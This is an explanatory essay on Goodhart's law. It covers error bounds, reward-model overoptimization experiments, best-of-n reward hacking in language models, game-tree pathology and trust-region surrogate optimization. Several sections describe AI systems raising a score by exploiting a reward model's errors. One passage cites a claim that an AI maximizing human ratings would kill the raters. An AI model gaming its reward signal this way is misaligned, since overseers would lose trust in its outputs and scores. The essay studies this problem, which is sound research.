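A worse option x can be chosen over b only if error(x) − error(b) is at least as large as the difference in their true values. The worse of the two holiday flats was chosen because its error of +3 exceeded the gap of 2. Underestimating a bad option does no harm, because the agent wasn't going to choose it anyway. If the photographs had made the worse flat look like a 1, an error of −4, the agent would still have chosen the better flat.

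Underestimating the best option does little harm if there is another nearly as good that the agent doesn't badly underestimate. Suppose the agent underestimates some option g by no more than ε and overestimates no option by more than ε. Then U(c) ≥ U(g) − 2ε, by the same steps as before. The agent needs only one good option that it doesn't badly underestimate, but it must avoid badly overestimating any of the bad ones. A larger set of options makes it easier to meet the condition on good options and harder to meet the one on bad options.

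### Approximation or generalization

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, concludes from the 2ε result that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. In *The Plan - 2023 Version* he illustrates this with a Soviet nail factory that makes huge quantities of useless thumbtacks when planners judge it by the number of nails, and big useless lumps of metal when they switch to weight. Each measure worked for ordinary nails but failed completely for the things the factory went on to make, rather than being slightly wrong everywhere.

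Eli Tyre challenged Wentworth on this in a dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. They were discussing a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI alignment researcher, that an AI which perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the raters, because people make systematic errors. Tyre wondered why a reward model that was a little off in a predictable direction would be so bad. Wentworth replied that such a model would be fine if it were only a little off everywhere, but that human ratings are often spectacularly far from what people want.

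Tyre's counterexample came from his own life. At 20 he decided to maximize the number of pages he read per day, so he drifted towards lighter books that were quicker to read and got very little of what he cared about. This happened because the metric captured his goal imperfectly, not because easy books were an unusual region where it had never been tried.

The 2ε result settles part of this. If an agent maximizes an estimate and ends up with an option worth R less than the best one, the estimate must be off by at least R/2 on one of those two options. Suppose a day with a demanding book is worth 20 points more to Tyre than a day with a thriller, but he reads fewer pages. Any conversion of pages into points that gives more pages a higher score will be wrong by at least 10 points about one of those days. So pages per day was never a good approximation in Wentworth's sense. Tyre largely accepted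 that the dangerous cases are those where the estimate is wildly wrong somewhere.

Tyre has a point, though, that the result doesn't show *why* the error is large. "Generalization" suggests that the estimate was good on familiar options and failed on unfamiliar ones. That fits the nail factory and the blocked on-ramps, but not Tyre's thrillers or the optimizer's curse, which occurs even among ordinary options. A comment under *The Plan - 2023 Version* offers an explanation that covers both kinds of case. Grades are a poor target because there are several ways to raise them, including cheating and memorizing, and only some make a person better at a job. Pages per day has the same weakness, since a reader can increase it by reading for longer or by choosing easier books.

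An agent also does not strictly need an estimate that is accurate everywhere. Wentworth notes that the estimate can sometimes be further off where both it and the true value are very low. Whether it can depends on the environment and on how capable the optimizer is, because an agent that can reach only poor options still has to rank them correctly. In a comment on the dialogue, Thomas Kwa pointed out another exception, the light-tailed case from *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, in which selecting harder keeps increasing the true value even though no ε bounds every error.

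### Whether hard search must eventually fail

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on how hard they optimize. They describe three errors that keep a trained model from being the best possible one by its own objective. *Approximation error* arises because a finite model can't represent every function, *estimation error* because the training data are a limited sample, and *optimization error* because training stops before it finds the best settings. The written objective also never quite matches what the developer wants. They argue that strong optimization can turn such gaps into serious failures, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimization it takes.

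Maier and colleagues are right that the model falls short of the best possible one if any of the three errors is above zero, since none of them can be negative. But the shortfall can be tiny. If an estimate is wrong about every option but never by more than 0.001, the option chosen by unlimited search is at most 0.002 worse than the best one. To show that unavoidable error leads to serious failure, they also need to show that the errors are large for some options and that the search reaches those options.

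Optimization error is an unusual item on Maier and colleagues' list because it can protect the developer. An agent that stops early is less likely to reach the option with the largest overestimate. They suggest stopping training early as one way to impose a limit, which means deliberately accepting more optimization error.

They rely on the theorems about tails for the missing step. They acknowledge that these theorems cover only particular distributions, but infer that failure becomes more likely as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's. They consider a heavy tail likely for general-purpose AI, because the written objective leaves many directions open and the gap between it and what developers want can grow in any of them. This is a plausible judgement about AI systems, but it doesn't follow from the errors being above zero.

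The theorems also allow milder outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors that follow an exponential distribution. If the errors average 0.1, their formula implies that the true value of the selected options levels off at about 0.9 as the agent selects harder. But a lighter error tail can also make the true value fall faster, as in the heavy-tailed example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, where low-value options tend to get the largest overestimates.

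People can often judge a result that they couldn't have specified. The holidaymaker has no formula for enjoyment, yet can rate a flat after staying in it. So errors can often be sampled even if human goals can't be written in mathematical terms, which is the basis for the claim that nobody can know the distribution of the errors or locate the breaking point. Suppose an agent tests 3,000 randomly drawn options and finds no error larger than 1 point. It can then be 95% confident that larger errors affect fewer than 1 option in 1,000. If it picks the highest-scoring of ten new draws, the chance that any of the ten has such an error is below 1%. If none does, its choice is at most 2 points worse than the truly best of the ten. The agent still doesn't know where the breaking point is, but it has found an amount of search that is probably safe.

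Such tests can justify only a modest amount of search. To choose the best of a million draws with the same confidence, the agent would have to test about 300 million options. The tests also have to measure the true objective. This is impossible for a goal like AIXI's, and doubtful when human raters misjudge the outputs that score highest. In those situations, Maier and colleagues are right that the agent can't find the breaking point by testing.

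They propose to stop optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, but a developer who has no idea where the breaking point lies can't tell whether a given limit leaves any margin. Methods that deliberately limit search therefore need some other information, such as a base distribution on which the average error is known to be small.

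## Experiments in which harder search gave worse results

To find the point where harder search starts to give worse results, experimenters can let a program optimize an estimate of the true objective, then score its choices with the true objective, which the program could not use. The results range from steady improvement to complete collapse.

### Evolution on a neural network's estimates

Engineers at Honda's European research laboratory found some early evidence when they used an *evolution strategy* to design turbine blades. This method makes randomly altered copies of a few designs, keeps the copies that score highest and repeats. To save time, the engineers replaced the true score U with the output Û of a small neural network trained on points from an earlier run. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found that the strategy converges on the wrong answer if the network has false optima.

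*Approximate Fitness Functions* (Jin and Sendhoff, 2006), a patent on the same method, first uses two standard test functions as U, inverted here so that higher is better. The Ackley function has many small peaks around one tall one. The Rosenbrock function has a ridge that is easy to find, but its highest point is hard to locate. Even with only two variables, the networks had false optima on both functions, and the search went to them. On the Rosenbrock function, the point the network rated highest lay in a region where the true value was very poor. The training points had come from an earlier evolutionary run, so they covered the space unevenly.

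Adding 150 random training points fixed the problem in two dimensions. In twelve dimensions, adding 450 random points to 1,000 others did not fix it, although the network fitted its training data well. A grid of 150 points in two dimensions has about 12 points along each axis, while a grid of 450 points in twelve dimensions has fewer than two.

Jin and Sendhoff then measured how many true evaluations the search needed. Each generation contained 12 new designs, and they scored some with U and the rest with the network. When they chose the designs to score with U at random, the search on the twelve-variable Ackley function converged properly only if they scored at least 9 of the 12 with U. Choosing the designs that the network rated highest worked much better, and when they also retrained the network on the new results, about half of the designs were enough. On the Rosenbrock function, they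 needed to score 6 of the 12 with U, or 5 with retraining.

For the turbine blade, U combined the pressure lost in the airflow with the angle at which the air left the blade, both computed by a slow fluid-dynamics program. One run mixed network estimates with 874 calls to this program and reached a pressure loss of 0.110. A run that used only the program, with about the same number of calls, reached 0.113. Lower is better, so the network helped slightly, and it cut the computing time by over 30%. The patent reports no blade run that relied on the network alone, so the evidence of failure comes from the test functions.

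Some designers can't run any new evaluations. In 2021 Brandon Trabucco and colleagues studied programs that fit a neural network to a fixed set of past designs and then adjust a design to raise the network's estimate of its score. This search tends to leave the region covered by the data and end at designs whose scores the network greatly overestimates, so they trained the network to give such designs lower estimates. Their later benchmark, Design-Bench, includes DNA sequences, superconducting materials and robot bodies. For some of its tasks, another learned model supplies U, because nobody can manufacture and test every proposed design.

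### Translation and school mathematics

In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne studied a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. Here Û is that probability, and U is the quality of the translation. Translation programs of this kind normally use *beam search*, which builds a translation word by word and keeps only a few promising beginnings. Stahlberg and Byrne instead used an exact search, which always finds the most probable translation. For more than half of the sentences in a standard English–German test set, the most probable translation contained no words.

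The network multiplies together the probabilities of successive words, so every added word lowers the translation's probability. A correct translation of 20 words, each with a probability of 0.7, has a probability of about 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 would score higher. Beam search rarely found the empty translation, even when it kept 100 partial translations, so its failure to maximize Û gave better results as measured by U.

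In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write many solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems. They trained a second model, a *verifier*, to predict whether a solution was correct, and submitted the solution it scored highest. Accuracy rose until there were about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They suspected that searching through more solutions turned up wrong ones that the verifier scored highly.

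### The fitted curves

These experiments found failures but didn't show how the loss depends on the estimate's quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for *reward models*, which are trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its score, the "gold" reward, was U. They labelled pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The smaller models' scores were Û.

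They increased the search in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, with up to 60,000 answers per prompt. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to produce answers with higher scores. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the estimate continued to rise. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curves that fitted the gold reward were

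best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how steeply the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula, which covers best-of-n, using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since the KL divergence is d squared, the whole gain disappears at four times the divergence of the peak. Reaching that point takes many more draws, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak were at 100 draws, the gain would not disappear until about 5 million. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak, but a training run can get that far without drawing millions of answers.

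Larger reward models raised the peak and delayed the decline, and the coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. More training data also helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons, but repeating the same data four times did not. The size of the language model that wrote the answers made little difference to where the decline began. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

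Gao and colleagues also inferred the kind of error from the shape of the curve. If the estimate were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the shrinkage formula would hold and the gold reward would always rise along with the estimate. The gold reward fell, so the error could not have been only noise of that kind. They mainly blame extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, but a reward model that learns to score longer answers higher will keep doing so after the extra length has stopped helping.

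One sample prompt, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows a limit of the method. With 10 draws, the winning answer was "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, the winner was a confused sentence about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge, which few people would do. The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from the large gold model, so it cannot detect errors that both models share.

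The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on human preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits their results. In that experiment, U was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

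### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose that true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that M comparisons are available, and that a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. They prove that no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

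σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence from the original model. The second term has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the value of any other answer, so an agent can at best pick the top one of those 2pM. The highest of many normally distributed values grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

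To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and estimates from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gold reward that each estimate reached at any number of draws. As they raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, this peak followed √log M closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest model (1 would be a perfect fit). Plain log M fitted that model almost as well, at 0.990. Under either formula, the peak grows slowly with more data; 500 times as much raises √log M by only 40%. The trend also held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

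### Whether there is always a single peak

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study when best-of-n selection goes wrong. *Reward hacking* is the usual AI term for raising a score by exploiting its faults, and "inference-time" means that the model's training is finished and the search is only among its answers. They prove that, as n grows, the average true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. This result is weaker than the theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", suggests, because it allows for steady improvement.

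The rise and fall can be explained by ranking all possible answers by their estimates, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The winner among n draws has an average rank of n/(n + 1), so as n grows, the winner tends to come from a smaller fraction at the top. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the estimate match the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. If the reversal affects the top 5%, a single draw usually avoids it, but with 50 draws the winner has a 92% chance of coming from that 5%.

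The theorem as stated is too general, however, because it lets the true reward depend on the rank in any bounded way. Suppose an answer of rank u is worth

u − 0.6u¹⁰ + 0.2u¹⁰⁰.

The average true reward of the best of n is then

n/(n + 1) − 0.6n/(n + 10) + 0.2n/(n + 100).

The expected true reward rises from 0.45 for a single draw to 0.64 for six, falls to 0.54 for eighty, and then climbs back towards 0.60, so it changes direction twice. It is guaranteed to change direction no more than once only if the true reward changes direction at most once as the rank increases. Developers who see performance drop therefore can't be sure that they have passed the only peak, or the highest one.

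Khalaf and colleagues also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one and used them to select from up to 12,600 answers per prompt. With some of the small models, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of answers increased. When an estimate conflicts with the true reward from the start, it is best not to select at all.

### Measurements against correct answers and robot tasks

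A gold model is still a model, so tests against something more reliable are valuable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, counted correct answers to reasoning problems. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a general-purpose reward model picked one.

| Test | Highest accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
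| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On the last test, selection eventually removed nine tenths of the correct answers. The true objective here is clear, since an answer is either right or wrong. But the estimate came from a reward model that was not designed for this task. It judged answers in general and did not check the reasoning. Yu and colleagues reduced the decline by penalizing unusual answers, a kind of remedy that a later section covers.

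In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot-control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted which would make the most progress without breaking a safety rule. The robot was also simulated, so the experimenters could introduce specific faults into the simulator that made the predictions. In some runs, its object positions were off by about 10 centimetres. In others, its robot arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands.

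| Setting | Number of proposals | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases, accurate predictions | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 cases, faulty predictions | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Obstacle avoidance, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
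| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Khattar and colleagues picked the last three rows because they show large reversals. The soda and banana tasks had only ten runs at each setting, so the fall from 50% to 10% was a fall from five successes to one. Across all 60 cases, more search helped slightly even with faulty predictions. The faults removed about half of the improvement in safe completion and four fifths of the reduction in violations.

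Their analysis of single decisions is stronger evidence of what went wrong. Using the same saved situations and proposals, they discarded every proposal the faulty simulator predicted would be unsafe and chose the highest-scoring one that remained. Choosing from 5 proposals led to 95 decisions that were actually unsafe, and choosing from 75 led to 161. A safety filter based on the same predictions can't catch these actions, since the simulator predicted they would be safe.

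### Looking further ahead in games

A game-playing program can also search harder by looking more moves ahead. It estimates how good the positions it reaches are, then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found that in some simple games, searching deeper makes the program more likely to choose a bad move, an effect called *game-tree pathology*.

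The reason is that the program selects the highest estimate at one level and the lowest at the next, so errors can influence every choice on the way back. Consider a game with two moves in each position, in which every position is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose that 62% of positions are won, a share that then stays the same at every level, and that the two positions a player can move to are unrelated. If the program misjudges 10% of the positions where its search stops, however deep that is, its errors grow as follows:

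| Additional moves of lookahead | Positions misjudged at the start of the search |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |

Yet chess and Go programs gain from looking further ahead. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson had versions of his chess machine Belle play each other at different search depths, and each additional level added roughly 200 rating points, enough to win about three games in four. In 2017 DeepMind reported that its Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it searched ahead and 3,055 when it played the move its neural network ranked highest without searching.

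Neither of the assumptions behind the table holds in chess or Go. Neighbouring positions resemble each other. For example, a player who is a queen ahead usually remains ahead after either of two moves. Nau showed that this similarity can remove the pathology. The estimate also often becomes more reliable deeper in the tree, because a few more moves may settle a capture or end the game. In the example above, an extra move of lookahead neither helps nor hurts if the program misjudges 8.5% of the deeper positions instead of 10%.

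### Why search helps in some cases and not in others

Searching ahead in chess can replace an estimate with a fact, such as a checkmate verifiable from the rules. Drawing another answer from a language model doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and it adds an answer that the reward model might score wrongly. The closest equivalent to lookahead is to use some of the extra computation to check answers better.

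Checking candidate answers has had some success in recent systems that search the web to answer difficult questions. *FineVerify* (2026) breaks each question into smaller ones and checks every candidate answer against evidence for each part. Accuracy on the BrowseComp-Plus test rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 67.5% with 12 and 70.0% with 16. Another method, which had a model combine all the attempts, stopped improving after 12. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that adding a verifier improves accuracy faster than additional searching alone. Checking an answer in this kind of task is often much easier than finding it, which keeps the verifier's errors small.

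However, these tests went up to only 16 draws, which corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 1.8. Yu and colleagues went up to 512 draws, and Gao and colleagues up to 60,000. The steady rise up to 16 draws could still be followed by a decline.

Even an objective check can limit what search achieves. Programmers often test AI-written code by running it on a few examples, and some wrong programs pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes earlier findings that these false passes limit the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach, and that the best number of attempts is often small. Suppose an AI keeps trying until a program passes, and 10% of wrong programs pass. If 30% of its attempts at a task are correct, then 81% of the programs that pass will be correct, no matter how many attempts it makes. On a harder task, where only 1% of attempts are correct, only 9% of the programs that pass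 will be correct. Harder tasks also take more attempts, so additional attempts go mostly to tasks where passing is weak evidence that a program is correct. These attempts still add some correct programs, but they can do more harm than good if a wrong program is worse than no program.

In this example, accuracy levels off instead of falling, because all the wrong programs that pass look equally good. Accuracy falls only if the estimate ranks bad options above good ones, as the reward models did when there were hundreds of answers to choose from. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, accuracy can't fall if each answer's score is its posterior mean given all the comparisons, as in Smith and Winkler's remedy. The reward models' scores in these experiments lacked this property, because training gave the models little information about the unusual answers that a long search finds.

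## Checking estimates against the true objective: refitting and trust regions

An agent that can test the true objective U, even if each test takes substantial resources, can correct its surrogate's errors as it searches. It finds the option that the surrogate rates highest, evaluates U there, refits the surrogate to include the result, and repeats. The agent then learns about the unusual options that its search tends to find.

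### Refitting the surrogate

Engineers often stop after one round of fitting and testing. Booker, Dennis and colleagues (1998), in *A Rigorous Framework for Optimization of Expensive Functions by Surrogates*, call the standard practice a "one-shot approach", in which engineers spend nearly all their simulations on fitting the surface and only one on testing its peak. If that design turns out badly, they have no next step.

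Siefert, Torczon and Trosset, in *Model-Assisted Pattern Search Methods for Optimizing Expensive Computer Simulations*, measured how much this worsens results. They allowed each method 50 evaluations of U and ran it 1,000 times on each test function. A run succeeded if its final value was closer to the highest peak than to the second highest.

| Method | Shekel function, 4 variables | Hartman function, 3 variables | Hartman function, 6 variables |
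|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot surrogate | 0 | 629 | 0 |
| Direct search without a surrogate | 28 | 525 | 0 |
| Surrogate refitted after every test | 261 | 897 | 566 |

With only two variables, the one-shot method usually did better than refitting, because 49 points cover a plane fairly well. With more variables it did very badly.

As a safeguard, the refitting method in this comparison always tested a new point on a grid, and it made the grid finer only after testing all the neighbours of its best point without finding an improvement. *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces* (Jones, 2001) shows with examples in one variable that refitting without a safeguard can get stuck.

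In the first example, the agent tests a two-peaked function U at eight points and fits a quadratic curve, which has only one hump. The top of the hump isn't near either peak. The agent tests U there and refits, but the extra point hardly moves the top, and further rounds bring no improvement. A quadratic curve has only three adjustable numbers, so it can't match the shape of U however much data the agent collects.

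A curve that passes through every tested point, such as a spline, does get more accurate with each test. In Jones's second example, the agent fits a spline to the same eight points and finds a peak very precisely within three rounds, but it is the lower of the two peaks.

The agent can also stop at a point that is not a peak at all. Suppose x can be anything between −1 and 1, the true objective is

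U(x) = 1 + x − x² − x³,

and the agent has tested −1, 0 and 1, with results of 0, 1 and 0. The simplest smooth curve through these results is 1 − x², which peaks at 0. The agent has already tested 0, so it learns nothing new and the curve stays the same. But U is still rising at 0 and reaches about 1.19 at x = 1/3. Jones notes that the curve's peak is unlikely to fall exactly on a tested point. But a practical program needs a rule for stopping, and a program that stops when the peak is very close to a tested point could make this mistake.

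The earlier inequality, regret ≤ error(c) − error(b), shows what refitting achieves. Suppose the agent stops because it has already tested c, the option with the highest estimate. If the surface passes through all the test results, the error at c is zero, so

regret ≤ −error(b).

Refitting removes the harm from overestimates, because the search leads the agent to test them. Underestimates can still cause harm, because the agent has no reason to test an option that looks bad. The agent therefore loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best option. In the example, the curve gives x = 1/3 a value of 0.89, which is 0.30 too low, and the agent loses 0.19.

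Finding the overestimates can take many tests. In the earlier example, the agent had good estimates of ten options worth 1 and poor estimates of 1,000 worthless ones. If it tested them from the highest estimate down, it would test about 125 worthless options before reaching a good one. Refitting is much faster when neighbouring options share errors, because one test then corrects many estimates.

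### Evolution control

Programs that evolve designs over many generations must also choose when to score them with U and when to use the surrogate. Jin's *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* uses the term *evolution control* for mixing true and estimated scores in one run. In individual-based control, which Jin and Sendhoff tried on their test functions, the program scores only some of the designs in each generation with U. In generation-based control, it scores whole generations with U, either at regular intervals or whenever the search has settled on a peak of the surrogate.

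A fixed schedule doesn't respond to changes in the surrogate's accuracy, which can be large during a run. Jin reports that fixed schedules can make the search swing back and forth when the surrogate's errors are large. An adaptive schedule uses U more often when the surrogate's recent predictions have been poor and less often when they have been good. One of the adaptive schemes Jin describes takes its rule from trust-region methods, which adjust the agent's reliance on the surrogate after every test.

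### The trust-region algorithm

A *trust region* is the area around the current point where the agent relies on its estimate. Mathematicians developed trust-region methods for estimates built from a function's slope and curvature at a single point. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models* (Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, 1998) showed that the same method works with almost any estimate an engineer might use, including a simplified simulation.

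The agent starts at a point x with a radius Δ and repeats these steps:

1. Build an estimate Û that has the same value and the same slope as U at x.
2. Find the step s, no longer than Δ, that leads to the highest estimate.
3. Evaluate U at x + s and divide the actual gain by the predicted gain:

   r = (U(x + s) − U(x)) / (Û(x + s) − U(x)).

4. Move to x + s if U is higher there. Otherwise, stay at x.
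5. Reduce the radius if r is below 0.10, increase it if r is above 0.75, and otherwise leave it alone.

The thresholds of 0.10 and 0.75 are typical values, not part of the theory. The radius doesn't shrink when U improves by more than the estimate predicted, because that error doesn't lead the agent to a bad option.

Suppose U(x) = −x², which is highest at 0. The agent starts at x = 2 with a trust-region radius of 4 and uses the tangent line there as its estimate. The value and slope of U at x = 2 are both −4, so the line is Û(x) = 4 − 4x.

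| Step | Radius | Point tested | Predicted gain | Actual gain | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 16 | 0 | 0 | Stay at 2 and halve the radius |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | Move to 0 and keep the radius |

At 0 the slope is zero, so the new line is flat and predicts no gain from any step, and the agent stops at the optimum. The earlier line has no highest point, so if the agent had followed it without any limit, it would have moved left forever. If the agent had kept the radius at 4 and accepted every step, it would have jumped between 2 and −2 forever.

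An estimate rarely starts with the right value and slope, but the agent can correct both. For example, if a fast simulation scores a design at 8 and an accurate one scores it at 10, the agent can multiply the fast simulation's scores by 1.25. If it also knows both slopes at that design, it can vary this factor linearly as it moves away, so that the slopes match there too. Alexandrov and colleagues describe this correction, which engineers already used. The corrected estimate keeps whatever the fast simulation gets right about the wider shape of U, so the agent can often take longer steps than it could with a straight-line estimate.

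The ratio r can also help the agent decide which model to use. If a low-compute model keeps predicting well, one that uses even less compute may be enough. If it predicts badly, the agent can switch to a more accurate model instead of shrinking the radius. Alexandrov's *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO* extends the method to designs that must satisfy constraints, such as limits on stress. For these designs, the agent compares predicted and actual changes in a score that combines the objective with any constraint violations.

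### Why the agent can't exploit an error for long

In the worked example, the line's error at a distance d from the starting point is exactly d², while the gain it predicts is 4d. The ratio is therefore

r = (4d − d²) / 4d = 1 − d/4.

The error cancels the whole predicted gain at a distance of 4, half of it at 2, and only a tenth at 0.4. Halving the distance halves the predicted gain but divides the error by four, so a small enough step always produces most of its predicted gain. The same conclusion holds for any smooth objective U, as long as the estimate has the right value and slope at the current point and U is not flat there.

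The agent can still choose a greatly overestimated option within the radius. It then tests the option, finds that it is no better than the current one, stays where it is and shrinks the radius. This wastes one evaluation but loses no true value. A false optimum outside the radius can't affect the search until the radius grows, which happens only after the estimate has predicted well.

The method requires the estimate to be right only about the next step, which is a much weaker condition than the uniform error bound. It doesn't remove the errors or measure them across the whole space.

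### What the theorem promises

Alexandrov and colleagues adapt a convergence theorem by Michael Powell. The theorem assumes that U has an upper limit and a continuously varying slope, and that the curvature of the estimates stays within a fixed bound. The predicted gain from each step must also be at least a fixed fraction of the gain that a straight-line estimate would predict within the radius. Under these conditions, the agent visits points where the slope of U is arbitrarily close to zero. If the agent also rejects steps whose r is positive but tiny, the slope tends to zero over the whole sequence of points.

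A point with zero slope is called a *stationary point*. It may be the best option, a lower peak, or a flat spot on the way up. Papers in this field call such methods "globally convergent", meaning that they reach a stationary point from any starting point, though not necessarily the global best. Jones gives an example in which the fitted surface peaks at a tested point and both the surface and the true objective have zero slope there, yet the point is not even a local optimum.

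A theorem by Aimo Törn and Antanas Žilinskas shows why there is no simple repair. To guarantee finding the best option for every continuous function, a search must come arbitrarily close to every point in the space. Jones concludes that, in practice, the agent must sometimes test regions it has neglected, and suggests using the surrogate's standard errors to find them.

The guarantee depends on three things that an agent may not have.

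- *True evaluations.* The agent has to compute U at every point it considers moving to. If the results are noisy, it may accept a step that makes things worse.
- *Accurate slopes.* The theory tolerates some inaccuracy. In the worked example, an agent that put the slope at −3 instead of −4 would still head the right way. If it put the slope at +1, it would always step to the right, every step would fail, and the radius would shrink towards zero. The agent would lose nothing, but it would never leave x = 2.
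- *Steps that it can undo.* Rejecting a design is easy when the test is a simulation. A fishery that tests a higher catch limit and sees the stock collapse can't go back to last year's stock.

### Methods that don't need slopes

Many simulations return a score but no slope, and estimating the slope from small changes to the input is unreliable when the scores have only a few correct digits. Booker and colleagues therefore built their method on *pattern search*, which compares points on a grid. The agent first uses the surrogate, by any method, to propose grid points, and tests them with the simulation. If none is better than the current point, the agent *polls*, testing the neighbouring grid points in every direction. If the poll also fails, the agent halves the grid spacing.

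A poll would help the agent that was stuck at 0 in the earlier example. With a spacing of 1, its neighbours are −1 and 1, which it already knows to be worse. It then halves the spacing, tests 0.5, where U is 1.125, and moves there.

Booker and colleagues prove that the method approaches a stationary point of any smooth objective, even when the variables are bounded. The theorem assumes nothing about the surrogate's accuracy. A useless surrogate wastes tests, but the polls still find an uphill step if there is one.

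This guarantee requires many evaluations because, for a problem with n variables, a failed poll takes between n and 2n. Booker and colleagues designed a helicopter rotor blade with 31 variables, so a failed poll would take between 31 and 62 simulations. In some runs, 60% of the attempts to simulate a permitted design returned no result. They treated each design that failed this way as infinitely bad, and proposed three designs at a time so that at least one was likely to produce a score.

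*A Surrogate Management Framework Using Rigorous Trust-Region Steps* (Gratton and Vicente, 2012) replaces the polls with trust-region steps. The agent again first tries any surrogate or rule of thumb, but accepts the result only if U rises by at least a minimum amount that depends on the trust-region radius Δ. Otherwise it takes a trust-region step using a local model fitted to nearby test results. The model must be *fully linear*, meaning that within the radius its value is wrong by at most a constant times Δ², and its slope by at most a constant times Δ.

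When r is low, the radius may be too large, or the model may be poor because the agent placed its tests badly. Gratton and Vicente's method first checks whether the model is fully linear. If it isn't, the agent runs more tests to improve it and keeps the radius unchanged. The agent shrinks the radius only when a fully linear model has predicted badly. Without this check, poor models could cause the radius to shrink to zero while the agent is still far from any stationary point.

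### Searches with many variables

Local models are especially useful when there are dozens of variables, because covering the whole space would take too many tests. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) introduced TuRBO, short for trust region Bayesian optimization. Its surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a value for every option, with a standard deviation for each prediction. TuRBO places a box around the best point found so far and chooses new tests only inside the box. In one illustration, the surrogate matches the true function almost exactly within the box but fits it poorly elsewhere.

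TuRBO doubles the size of the box after several improvements in a row and halves it after several failures in a row. It doesn't compute r, so a tiny improvement counts as a success even if the surrogate predicted a huge one. The size of the box therefore reflects the search's progress more than the accuracy of its predictions. When the box becomes too small, TuRBO starts again with a new one. *Memory-Guided Trust-Region Bayesian Optimization (MG-TuRBO) for High Dimensions* (2026) points out that restarting at a random location helps the search escape poor local peaks. TuRBO can also search many boxes at once and run more tests in the promising ones.

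On a robot-pushing task with 14 variables, TuRBO reached an average reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 evaluations. An earlier method had a reported median of 8.3 after 30,000 evaluations.

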